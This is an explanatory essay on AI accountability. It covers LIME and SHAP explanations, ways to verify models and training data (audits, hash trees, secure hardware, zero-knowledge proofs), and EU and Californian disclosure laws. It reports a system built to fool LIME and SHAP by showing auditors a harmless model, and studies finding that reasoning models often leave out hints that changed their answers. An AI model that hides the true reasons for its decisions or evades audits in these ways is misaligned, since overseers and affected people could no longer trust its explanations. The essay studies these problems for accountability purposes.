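An explanation can be clear and brief but still wrong. O'Shaughnessy notes that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, and that practitioners, with no reliable way to choose between them, tend to favour the method that matches their intuition.

Two of the most common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP starts from the model's average result for a reference group, then reveals the facts about the applicant one at a time and records how the expected result changes. The effect of a fact can depend on what came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of fact *i* is

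φᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of facts revealed before *i*, and *v* is the model's average result when those facts are fixed and the others vary as they do in the reference group.

In the hiring example, the model that copies the managers rejects the woman with a good test result and a career gap. If the reference group is all 400 trainees, the model would recommend 168 of them, an average of 42%. The average rises to 70%, the share of trainees without a gap, if every trainee's test result is set to good, and falls to zero if every trainee is given a gap.

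| Order | Contribution of the good test | Contribution of the career gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | +28 points | −70 points |
| Gap first | 0 | −42 points |
| Average | +14 points | −56 points |

The contributions add up to −42 points, which takes the average of 42% down to her result of zero. This is a reasonable account of what happened. But the company could instead choose a reference group made up only of trainees with career gaps. The model rejects all of them, so the average starts at zero and stays there, and the career gap's contribution is zero. The arithmetic is correct both times. An applicant who sees only the contributions can't tell that the company's choice of reference group has hidden the reason for her rejection.

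A developer can also deceive these methods through the model itself. The altered copies often look unlike any real person's record, and in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and others built a system that exploits this. It detects the copies and sends them to a harmless model, while real people's records go to a discriminatory one. In a test on records of criminal defendants, the discriminatory model decided by race alone, but the explanations highlighted features that had no effect on real defendants. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

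Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and many now produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer. Chen and others at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

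Planted hints are an artificial test, and rates of unfaithful reasoning seem to be much lower without them. Arcuschin and others (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is further south than place B and whether B is further south than A. A model that argues for "yes" both times has given at least one set of reasons that can't be right. A systematic pattern of this kind appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint.

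This is more reassuring for people who monitor models for elaborate plots than for a job applicant. A career gap or a foreign name is a simple cue that a model can react to without working anything out, and written reasoning is most likely to omit influences of this kind. Olmo 3's explanations of drug names, for example, seldom mentioned the endings it had relied on. An employer who asks a language model why it rejected a CV may therefore get an answer that is concise and intelligible, as the Court requires, but does not describe the procedure "actually applied".

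### Checking an explanation

The best way to check a model's stated reason for a decision is to change the fact in question and run the model again. For a language model that screens CVs, the checker needs the weights or stable access to the model, the system prompt, the exact CV and enough runs to average out the randomness. Suppose the model recommends an applicant in 80 of 200 runs with her real CV, and in 124 of 200 runs with the career gap removed. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the gap affects the decision whatever the model's stated reasons are.

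Checking a SHAP explanation requires more, because it takes the reference group as well as the model. Detecting a system like the one Slack and others built also requires the code that passes applicants to the model and a set of realistic records to run through that code. Finding out whether a rule disadvantages one group more than others requires data about many people. An open release provides most of these materials. They don't have to be public for this purpose, since a court or regulator could use them in private. But nobody outside the company can verify the explanation without them.

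Some lenders avoid part of the problem by using models simple enough to need no separate explanation. If a scorecard adds 20 points for five years in a job, anyone with the scorecard can work out the result. O'Shaughnessy reports that Regulation B may have pushed lenders towards such models, because it requires the reasons they give to accurately describe the factors they considered. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator warned that explanations from "approximate models" might not be accurate enough. Its position has since shifted with changes of administration.

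### The case for combining them

In an article for Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), the consultant Jose Luis Marín argues for using open data and explainability together. He imagines a bank whose system attributes a refusal to payment history (23%), job stability (38%) and current debt (32%). He also suggests that open data can validate explanations. For example, if a system attributes an asthma diagnosis partly to air pollution, someone could look up the air quality where the patient lives.

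That check is useful, but it doesn't test the explanation itself. The air quality records can show that the patient breathed polluted air, which makes the reason plausible, but not that the model took pollution into account. It might have ignored pollution and relied on the patient's age. To find out, somebody has to change the pollution figure and run the model again. Marín comes closer to this when he writes that training datasets would ideally be shared openly so that others could verify and replicate the training, though he accepts detailed descriptions of the data as a more realistic substitute.

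The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, makes a more limited argument that holds up better. It calls transparency about data a prerequisite for informed decisions and for regulation, but not a "silver bullet". Its researchers examined 54 AI systems involved in publicly reported incidents. Among the models with enough public information to evaluate, fewer than 40% had details of the data's size, its sources or how the developer had selected it. Anyone checking an explanation from one of the other systems would have had little information about the data behind it.

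In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford doubted that seeing inside a system makes anyone accountable for it. They argued that transparency achieves little when the people who can see a problem cannot make anyone fix it. They added that an organisation can disclose so much that the important parts are hard to find, and that a system may change after the public has looked at it. They wanted people to examine how a system works with the institutions and people around it, as well as what is inside it.

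Cases in this field largely support Ananny and Crawford. In October 2019, the Austrian customer won a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her a proper explanation. The city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment then decided that the company had already done enough, although it had provided nothing new, and she was still in court more than five years later. Likewise, LAION took its dataset down, but Thiel knew of no platform that had withdrawn a model trained on it. Still, disclosure helped even in the Austrian case. Because the company had given the customer a score, the court that later heard the case could compare it with the company's account and see that the account contradicted the real assessment. Ananny and Crawford give good reasons to back disclosure with powers and penalties, but not to abandon it.

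Privacy is harder to reconcile with either aim. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) arrange the values people want from such systems in a circle, with privacy opposite explainability. Publishing data usually threatens privacy more, because it exposes everyone in the dataset, while an explanation mostly gives one person information about herself. But checking that explanation can require other people's records, as the Austrian expert's list did.

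The amended AI Act makes the conflict explicit for bias tests. It lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when no other data will do. They must not let other parties access that data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect the people concerned, but they also mean that an outsider can't repeat the test on the same data. (A later section covers ways to check such claims without publishing the material.)

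| Issue | Open data | Explainability | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging a developer | Gives anyone evidence to examine | Gives the affected person grounds to object | Agree |
| Discrimination | Shows how groups fare | Identifies what counted against one person | Complement each other |
| False explanations | With open weights and code, lets outsiders test the stated reason | Supplies a specific claim to test | Complement each other |
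| Amount of detail | The more complete, the better | Short enough for the person to understand | Conflict if one document has to serve both |
| Trade secrets | Publication ends the secrecy | A court or authority can examine the secret in private | Conflict |
| Privacy | Can expose everyone in the dataset | Exposes fewer people, but checking it may require their records | Both conflict with privacy, open data usually more |

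## Checking claims when the material cannot be published

Developers give several reasons for withholding material, including privacy and trade secrets. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) report what 20 specialists told them about the obstacles to releasing AI systems in full. Their study, for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank, examines which AI systems could qualify as digital public goods, a label for open technology that serves development. As of 2025, the alliance behind the label had found no AI system that fully met its standard. Stinckwich and colleagues think the requirement for open training data may be partly why.

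### Reasons for withholding

Protecting personal data is the best reason developers have not to publish. A hospital that released its patient files would expose people who never agreed to it, and it could not take the files back, just as LAION could not recall the copies of its dataset. Privacy justifies limiting who sees the data, but someone should still be able to check it. Secrecy can also harm the people it is supposed to protect, since a patient whose file was used to train a model without her consent has no way of finding out.

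Copyright stops many developers from sharing their training data, even where the law lets them train on it, because publishing a corpus of novels would mean distributing the novels. An inspector can still search the data for an author's books without anyone receiving a copy. Shen and colleagues mention a US district court that allowed rights holders to inspect a developer's training data in this way. They also point out that disclosure can invite lawsuits, so a developer that cites authors' rights as a reason to withhold data may actually be trying to avoid being sued by those authors.

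Some data matters to a whole group. If speakers of a small language record their stories for a translation system, an open release lets any company use the recordings for any purpose. Stinckwich and colleagues say that full release can conflict with community rights, and they want people in developing countries to have a real say over systems built for them. This is a good reason to let the community, rather than the developer, decide who gets access. The community may well want its own checker, although it can be hard to settle who speaks for the community.

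Companies also have secrets that cost a lot to develop, such as the data mixture behind a good model, and security details that would help an attacker. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that much of this should stay confidential, but say that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and people hired to test their security. A company can show a secret to an auditor under contract and still keep it from the public and its competitors.

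Published weights can be misused, because anyone who downloads a capable model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Five of the 20 specialists warned of consequences such as cyberattacks, weapons or misinformation. These warnings are opinions, but CAISI and Anthropic found the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 easy to get around. Their tests don't show how much more damage an attacker could do with these models than with other tools. Withholding one model also achieves little once equally capable models are public.

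One specialist suggested releasing a system in stages, starting with research papers, then API access, and finally the weights once people understand the risks better. Outsiders could then test the model before its weights are released, which can't be undone. The case for secrecy is stronger for dangerous data, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen, because publishing it would directly help attackers and few people could check it anyway.

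### Membership queries and samples

In a membership query, an outsider submits a document and the developer answers yes or no, so the outsider has to trust both the answer and the search behind it. Exact searches miss reworded copies, and Shen and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this. A developer could delete every exact copy of a novel, keep lightly altered ones, and truthfully report that an exact search for the novel finds nothing.

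With sample access, the developer gives an outsider some of the documents, and the outsider has to trust whoever chose them. The experts who advised on AI for the digital public goods label recommended sample access, open subsets, synthetic data and instructions for applying for access when a developer can't publish everything. Synthetic data is the least useful of these for checking claims, because records the developer generated show the format of the real ones but not whether the real ones contain errors, test questions or somebody's medical history.

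### Private audits

An auditor can examine material the public never sees and publish only a conclusion. Readers then have to trust that the auditor is skilled and independent, and that the company showed the auditor everything relevant. How much they have to take on trust depends on the auditor's access, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access of the one below it.

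| Level | Length | Access added at this level | When it could be ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, some internal documents | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, subsets of the training data, interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
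| AAL-3 | Several years | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on the company's statements and cannot detect deliberate concealment or undisclosed training runs. That may be enough to confirm that a model refuses certain requests, but it would hardly help verify the claim "We trained on no medical records", because the auditor sees no training data. An auditor at AAL-2 could find records that are common in the subsets provided, but would need AAL-3 to search all the training data.

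The company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Even when an auditor is independent, the work can depend on the company's resources. OpenAI paid for the credits that the testing organisation METR used to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), whose headline puts the cost at $400,000 in tokens. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators, so they would depend less on the companies they assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that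 without such safeguards, outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Some American states have begun to build a system of this kind. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a 2026 Illinois law that requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. California has ordered standards for auditors and a state registry, and its law bars anyone not on the registry from auditing AI. Virginia is studying whether to introduce a licence.

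Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges will be much more useful if the auditors get access at AAL-2 than if they get only an API and a folder of documents.

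### Committing to a dataset with a hash tree

An auditor who arrives a year after training needs to know that the company hasn't changed the data since. The company can make this checkable by publishing a hash of the dataset at the start, as the maker of a secret test can do with its questions. But with a single hash, the company has to show the whole dataset to prove anything about one document. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, removes the need to show the rest.

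Suppose a developer has eight documents, D1 to D8, and hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. Repeating this gives h1234 and h5678, and repeating it again gives a single value called the root. The developer publishes the root, a string of 64 characters, on 1 March.

In June, a writer asks whether her essay was in the dataset. It was, as D6, so the developer sends her three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. She then does the following:

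1. She hashes her essay to get h6.
2. She hashes h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. She hashes h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. She hashes h1234 and h5678 together and compares the result with the root from 1 March.

If the two roots match, her essay was in the dataset that the developer committed to. The developer can't fake a match, because nobody knows a practical way to find other hashes that lead to the same root. The proof is also short, because each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash. For a billion documents, she would need 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes.

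The writer has not seen the other seven documents, but she has received h5, the hash of one of them, D5. If D5 is short and predictable, such as a form with a name and a date of birth, she could hash her guesses until one matches h5. To prevent this, the developer adds a secret random number to each document before hashing it and reveals that number only to the person entitled to the proof.

A published root also makes sampling much more reliable. After the developer publishes the root, an auditor can pick positions in the tree at random. The developer must then produce the documents at those positions, with their proofs, and can no longer choose clean ones.

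### Why absence is harder to prove

Now suppose the writer wants proof that her essay was not in the data. The developer can show her what is at one position in the tree, but the essay could be at another. Showing her every position would prove the essay was absent, but it would also reveal the whole dataset.

The developer can do better by sorting the documents by their hashes before building the tree. Suppose the essay's hash begins with 33, and the documents in fourth and fifth place have hashes that begin with 27 and 41. If the essay were in the list, it would have to be between those two, so the developer can show that it is absent by proving that they are neighbours. This works only if the whole list is in order. Otherwise the essay could be elsewhere, such as in seventh place. Someone therefore has to check the order of all the hashes, or the developer has to supply a cryptographic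 proof of it.

The secret random numbers also prevent the writer from working out where her essay belongs in the list unless she knows which number the developer would have added to it. If the developer could pick any number, it could always pick one that points to an empty place. The developer therefore has to derive all the numbers from one secret key, fixed in advance, and prove each time that it used that key.

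A proof of absence covers only the exact text, so it still succeeds if the dataset contains a slightly altered copy. It is also useless if the developer trained on the essay but left it out of the tree. To rule this out, someone has to show that the model's weights came from training on the data the root represents, for example by replaying the training steps.

Proving that every patient's file is absent from a dataset would not show that it contains no medical records, since the dataset could still hold retyped or translated versions. A checker has to read or search the documents themselves, and hashes don't allow that.

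### Tests inside secure hardware

Sometimes a developer won't share its model's weights, and an evaluator won't share its test questions in case the developer trains on them. They can still run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside.

The developer sends encrypted weights to a secure chip, and the evaluator sends encrypted questions. The chip returns the score and an attestation, which is a statement signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The attestation contains hashes of the program, the weights and the questions, so an outsider can confirm which program and files produced the score. The same method could search a private dataset and report only the number of matches.

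Both sides need to have read the program, because an attestation is just as valid for a program that leaks the weights or always reports 95% as for an honest one. They also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the chip has no exploitable flaws. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points to a history of side-channel vulnerabilities in Intel's two protection systems, SGX and TDX. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

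Vandendriessche and colleagues describe several systems that apply secure hardware to training. One, AICert, binds the training settings, the hashes of the datasets and the finished weights into one hardware-backed record. That would provide the missing connection between a published root and a model. However, AICert supports only fine-tuning in a predefined software package, and its record contains the hash of the starting weights but not their history.

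### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The prover expresses the computation as equations between polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker picks one of two billion points at random, a false equation passes at most one time in two million, and choosing from more points makes the risk negligible. Checking is therefore quick, but producing the proof takes much longer than the original computation.

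*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to verify test scores. The developer runs the model on public questions and releases the score with a proof that it was computed from the private weights. Relying on the proof means trusting the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not the developer or a chip manufacturer.

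*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule about the order of events. The developer first commits to the weights, then the auditor chooses the test questions, and finally the developer runs the test and proves the score. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the questions. The developer sees them when it runs the test, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

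These proofs have become much cheaper. The figures below come from different hardware and cover different tasks, so they give only a rough comparison.

| System | Weights in the model | What it proves | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit to the weights | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | A score on text chosen by the auditor | 131 seconds (the sum of separate benchmarks of the main operations) | Yes |
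| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | A text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion | By default, the one token that follows a text of about 1,000 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from *DiFR*. The figures for Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Solberg works for the company that developed Sable. He or she puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token answer at 6.4 cents, so proving 500 such answers would cost about $32. However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models, where a proof can show a customer that a host ran the model it advertises.

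FlashProve suits closed models better. A multiple-choice answer needs only one token, so at the speed Solberg reports, proving the answers to 500 such questions would take about 77 minutes on one H100. A test in which the model writes a program or a long argument would need more than one token per answer.

Sable and FlashProve avoid differences in rounding by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so they prove the output of that version rather than the original. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks. A proven score supports a claim about a product only if the company serves the whole-number version to its customers.

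Checkers who can accept less certainty can use methods that need less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* describes one that proves only a random selection of the model's layers, and its 2026 experiments include a single run with a 70-billion-weight model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead builds a hash tree over all the intermediate values of a model's run, then reveals some of them for checking. Building the tree took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-weight model, but the checker sees some of the weights.

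Proving how a developer trained a model still takes far longer. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, the 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B would take 2.3 years, and a language model's training step would surely take longer to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by training only a small add-on to the model. In its least demanding setting, a step takes about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps take about two days. Liang and colleagues instead prove only the finished model's test scores. Their method can show that a secret model passes a test, but not that the developer kept medical records out of its training data.

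### Signed bills of materials

Manufacturers use a bill of materials to list the parts in a product. Software companies have adopted the idea, and an AI bill of materials also lists the datasets, settings and weights. A model card contains some of the same information, but the developer writes it by hand and nothing ties it to the actual files.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record that contains signed hashes of each dataset, program and set of weights, with links from the finished model back to everything that went into it. Anyone who has the files can then detect a later change to any of them. Safronov and colleagues present this as a way to detect data poisoning, but it detects only tampering that happens after someone has signed the record. If an attacker planted documents on a website before the developer collected them, the hashes of those documents will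 still be valid. A record signed by the developer is also still the developer's own account, and the signature mainly makes it harder to change that account later.

AIBoMGen, a platform built by Vandendriessche and colleagues, has a third party sign the bill of materials for a trained model. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings. The platform trains the model itself, hashes all inputs and outputs, and returns the trained model with the signed bill of materials. Outsiders have to trust whoever runs the platform, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a consumer protection agency could back it.

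Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because code that the platform hasn't vetted could falsify the record. So far the platform trains only fairly simple models that classify or make predictions from tables and images. Leading AI companies write their own training software and run it on thousands of chips, so they are unlikely to accept such limits soon. The idea is more practical for a hospital or a bank that trains a small model and has to answer to a regulator.

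### Which claims need public release

Trusted access is enough when people can agree in advance exactly what to check. For example, a competent, independent checker can determine whether a model scores 82% on a certain test or whether a dataset contained a particular essay. The developer should commit to the material before the check so that everyone knows what the checker examined.

Public release matters most when nobody knows yet what to look for. Thiel searched LAION's dataset for abuse images without being hired to by LAION, and outsiders found the copied logic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data. A company that picks its own auditors and agrees the questions with them might never have asked about either problem. Broad claims, such as "Our filters removed harmful material", therefore need many checkers with different knowledge and suspicions, as do scientific findings that other researchers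 want to test with their own experiments. Public release also prevents a company from ending a checker's access after an unwelcome result or removing a paragraph from the checker's report.

But companies will not publish their payroll records, the models they use only internally, or their tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Without trusted access, realistically no one outside the company could check claims about these.

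A hospital that trains a diagnostic model on patient files could combine a public commitment to its data with an independent audit. It could publish its training code and, before training, the root of a hash tree over the files. An auditor whom the hospital can't dismiss would then pick positions in the tree at random, read those files and compare them with the consent forms. A patient who agreed to take part could get a proof that her file was in the dataset, but one who refused would depend on the auditor to search the full dataset for her file and confirm that the hospital trained on nothing else.

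## Laws that require disclosure of training data and evaluations

Developers can usually choose whether to publish their data or let an auditor see it, and most publish little. The European Union, California and New York have therefore passed laws that require some disclosure.

| Law | Who must disclose | What they disclose, and to whom | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | A training data summary to the public; technical documentation to regulators on request | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
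| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A high-level summary of training datasets to the public | No designated agency; the Attorney General can sue under a general consumer law | $2,500 per violation |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Safety plans and summaries of risk assessments to the public; serious incidents to the state | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
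| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same companies | Safety plans to the public; serious incidents to the state | The Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps that can make such laws ineffective. A law has a specification gap if disclosing the information it requires would not achieve the law's goal. It has an enforcement gap if nobody can make companies comply or check that what they disclose is true. It has an impact gap if even accurate disclosures do little to change what companies and the public do.

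### The EU's training data summary

The AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Developers of open-source models must do this too, although the Act exempts them from some other duties. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not delay this one, as IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* points out.

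Developers must publish a summary of their training data using a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, exercise their rights.

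| Part of the form | What the developer must state | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model, release date and any model it builds on; types of data, with the size of each in one of three ranges; languages; date of the latest data | Exact sizes and the mixture of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
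| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and of what type (text, images and so on) | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; a general description of the others | Names that are not public |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
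| User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which services | How much, and whose |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced it | The prompts and outputs |
| Other sources | A description, for example of printed material it scanned itself | Titles |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs from text mining, and how it removed illegal content | Details of its filters |

Some of these fields reveal very little. For text, the middle size range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which covers both OPEN-1B (400 billion tokens) and Olmo 3 (5.9 trillion). The think tank Open Future, which had proposed a stricter form with Mozilla, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had replaced precise figures with broad ranges.

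The list of domain names could be much more useful. A company that scraped 20 million domains would have to name the top 10%, or 2 million. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. But the list covers only websites that the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, count as a public dataset, so a developer that uses them does not have to list their domains. The MLex article *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule soon after the form came out.

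The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly. But the Commission's notice says the Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work. For domains missing from the list, the notice recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped and trained on a site's content.

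### What developers have published

For months, most large developers published no summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries in a January 2026 search, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

They graded the five documents on 242 details from the form, marking each detail as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0). They averaged the marks, giving more weight to important details, into one score for transparency and another for usefulness, meaning whether a reader could find, understand and act on the information. Apertus, the Swiss consortium's fully open model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and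 25%. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote only that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

These scores measure how well a company filled in the form, not whether its answers are true. Bria AI, which makes image generators, said it trained only on licensed data. The form has almost no questions about licensed data, so Bria earned an A for usefulness without having to name any licensor. The researchers also chose the weights themselves. One of them scored each summary before another checked it, so the lack of recorded disagreement between them is weak evidence that the scoring is reliable.

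Many more summaries appeared once the AI Office could fine companies. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the researchers work, keeps a public list of them. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in early August. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including summaries from all six large developers that had published nothing in January. Some of the growth reflects new models and longer searching, but the threat of fines probably explains much of it.

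The quality of the summaries has improved less. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded by December, ten earned at least a B for both transparency and usefulness, and none of the ten came from the largest developers. Summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all received a C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness. The lab also listed 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that it thought needed a summary but whose summaries it could not find. It calls that list preliminary, and some of the models may not need their own summary, because one document can cover several models whose summaries would be identical.

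In August, the lab reported that no provider had named the websites it scraped, although the form requires this. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl publishes a new version each time it crawls the web, so anyone who knew the version could search it for a particular page. Some companies, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers either, which makes it harder for website owners to block those crawlers.

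The lab also objected to vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. That statement is true whether or not Microsoft used the method, so checking it would not show what Microsoft did.

### Documentation for regulators

The AI Act also requires developers to keep up-to-date technical documentation, which the public does not see, and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers how they obtained, selected and cleaned their data, how many data points they used, and how much computing power training took. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter version. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the documentation must also describe the developer's tests and their results.

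The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documentation. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and tests, and publish a summary where necessary. Companies can sign individual chapters. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed only the one on safety and security.

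Signing the code does not guarantee that a company will follow it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories for releasing new models without a meaningful data summary. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in their transparency index, mostly because signatories disclosed more about how people use their models, rather than about training data.

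Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine companies for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which is the closest the Act comes to a check on accuracy. The Office could ask a developer for the records behind its public summary and compare the two, whereas a rights holder can read only the summary.

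The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative with them until then. The requests also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the Commission did not say which companies received them.

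It is too early to tell how thoroughly the Office will check the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. That is enough to read 80 summaries and notice that the domain lists are missing. Comparing the summaries with many terabytes of training data would take far more work, and the unit also has to test models for dangerous abilities.

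### California's training data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and how the developer cleaned it. Developers must say whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether they used synthetic data.

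Shen and colleagues trace how legislators loosened the bill's disclosure requirements as industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary", replaced exact numbers with general ranges, and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft.

The companies' responses vary in detail. OpenAI posted a short document saying that it uses public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, saying that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic posted a more detailed document and tried to address every item, but Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright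 or personal data.

AB 2013 does not set a standard format for training data summaries or assign an agency to check them. The Attorney General can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose, and they can't collect penalties. A company may therefore risk more by disclosing than by staying silent, because admitting that it used copyrighted books could help their authors in a much larger lawsuit.

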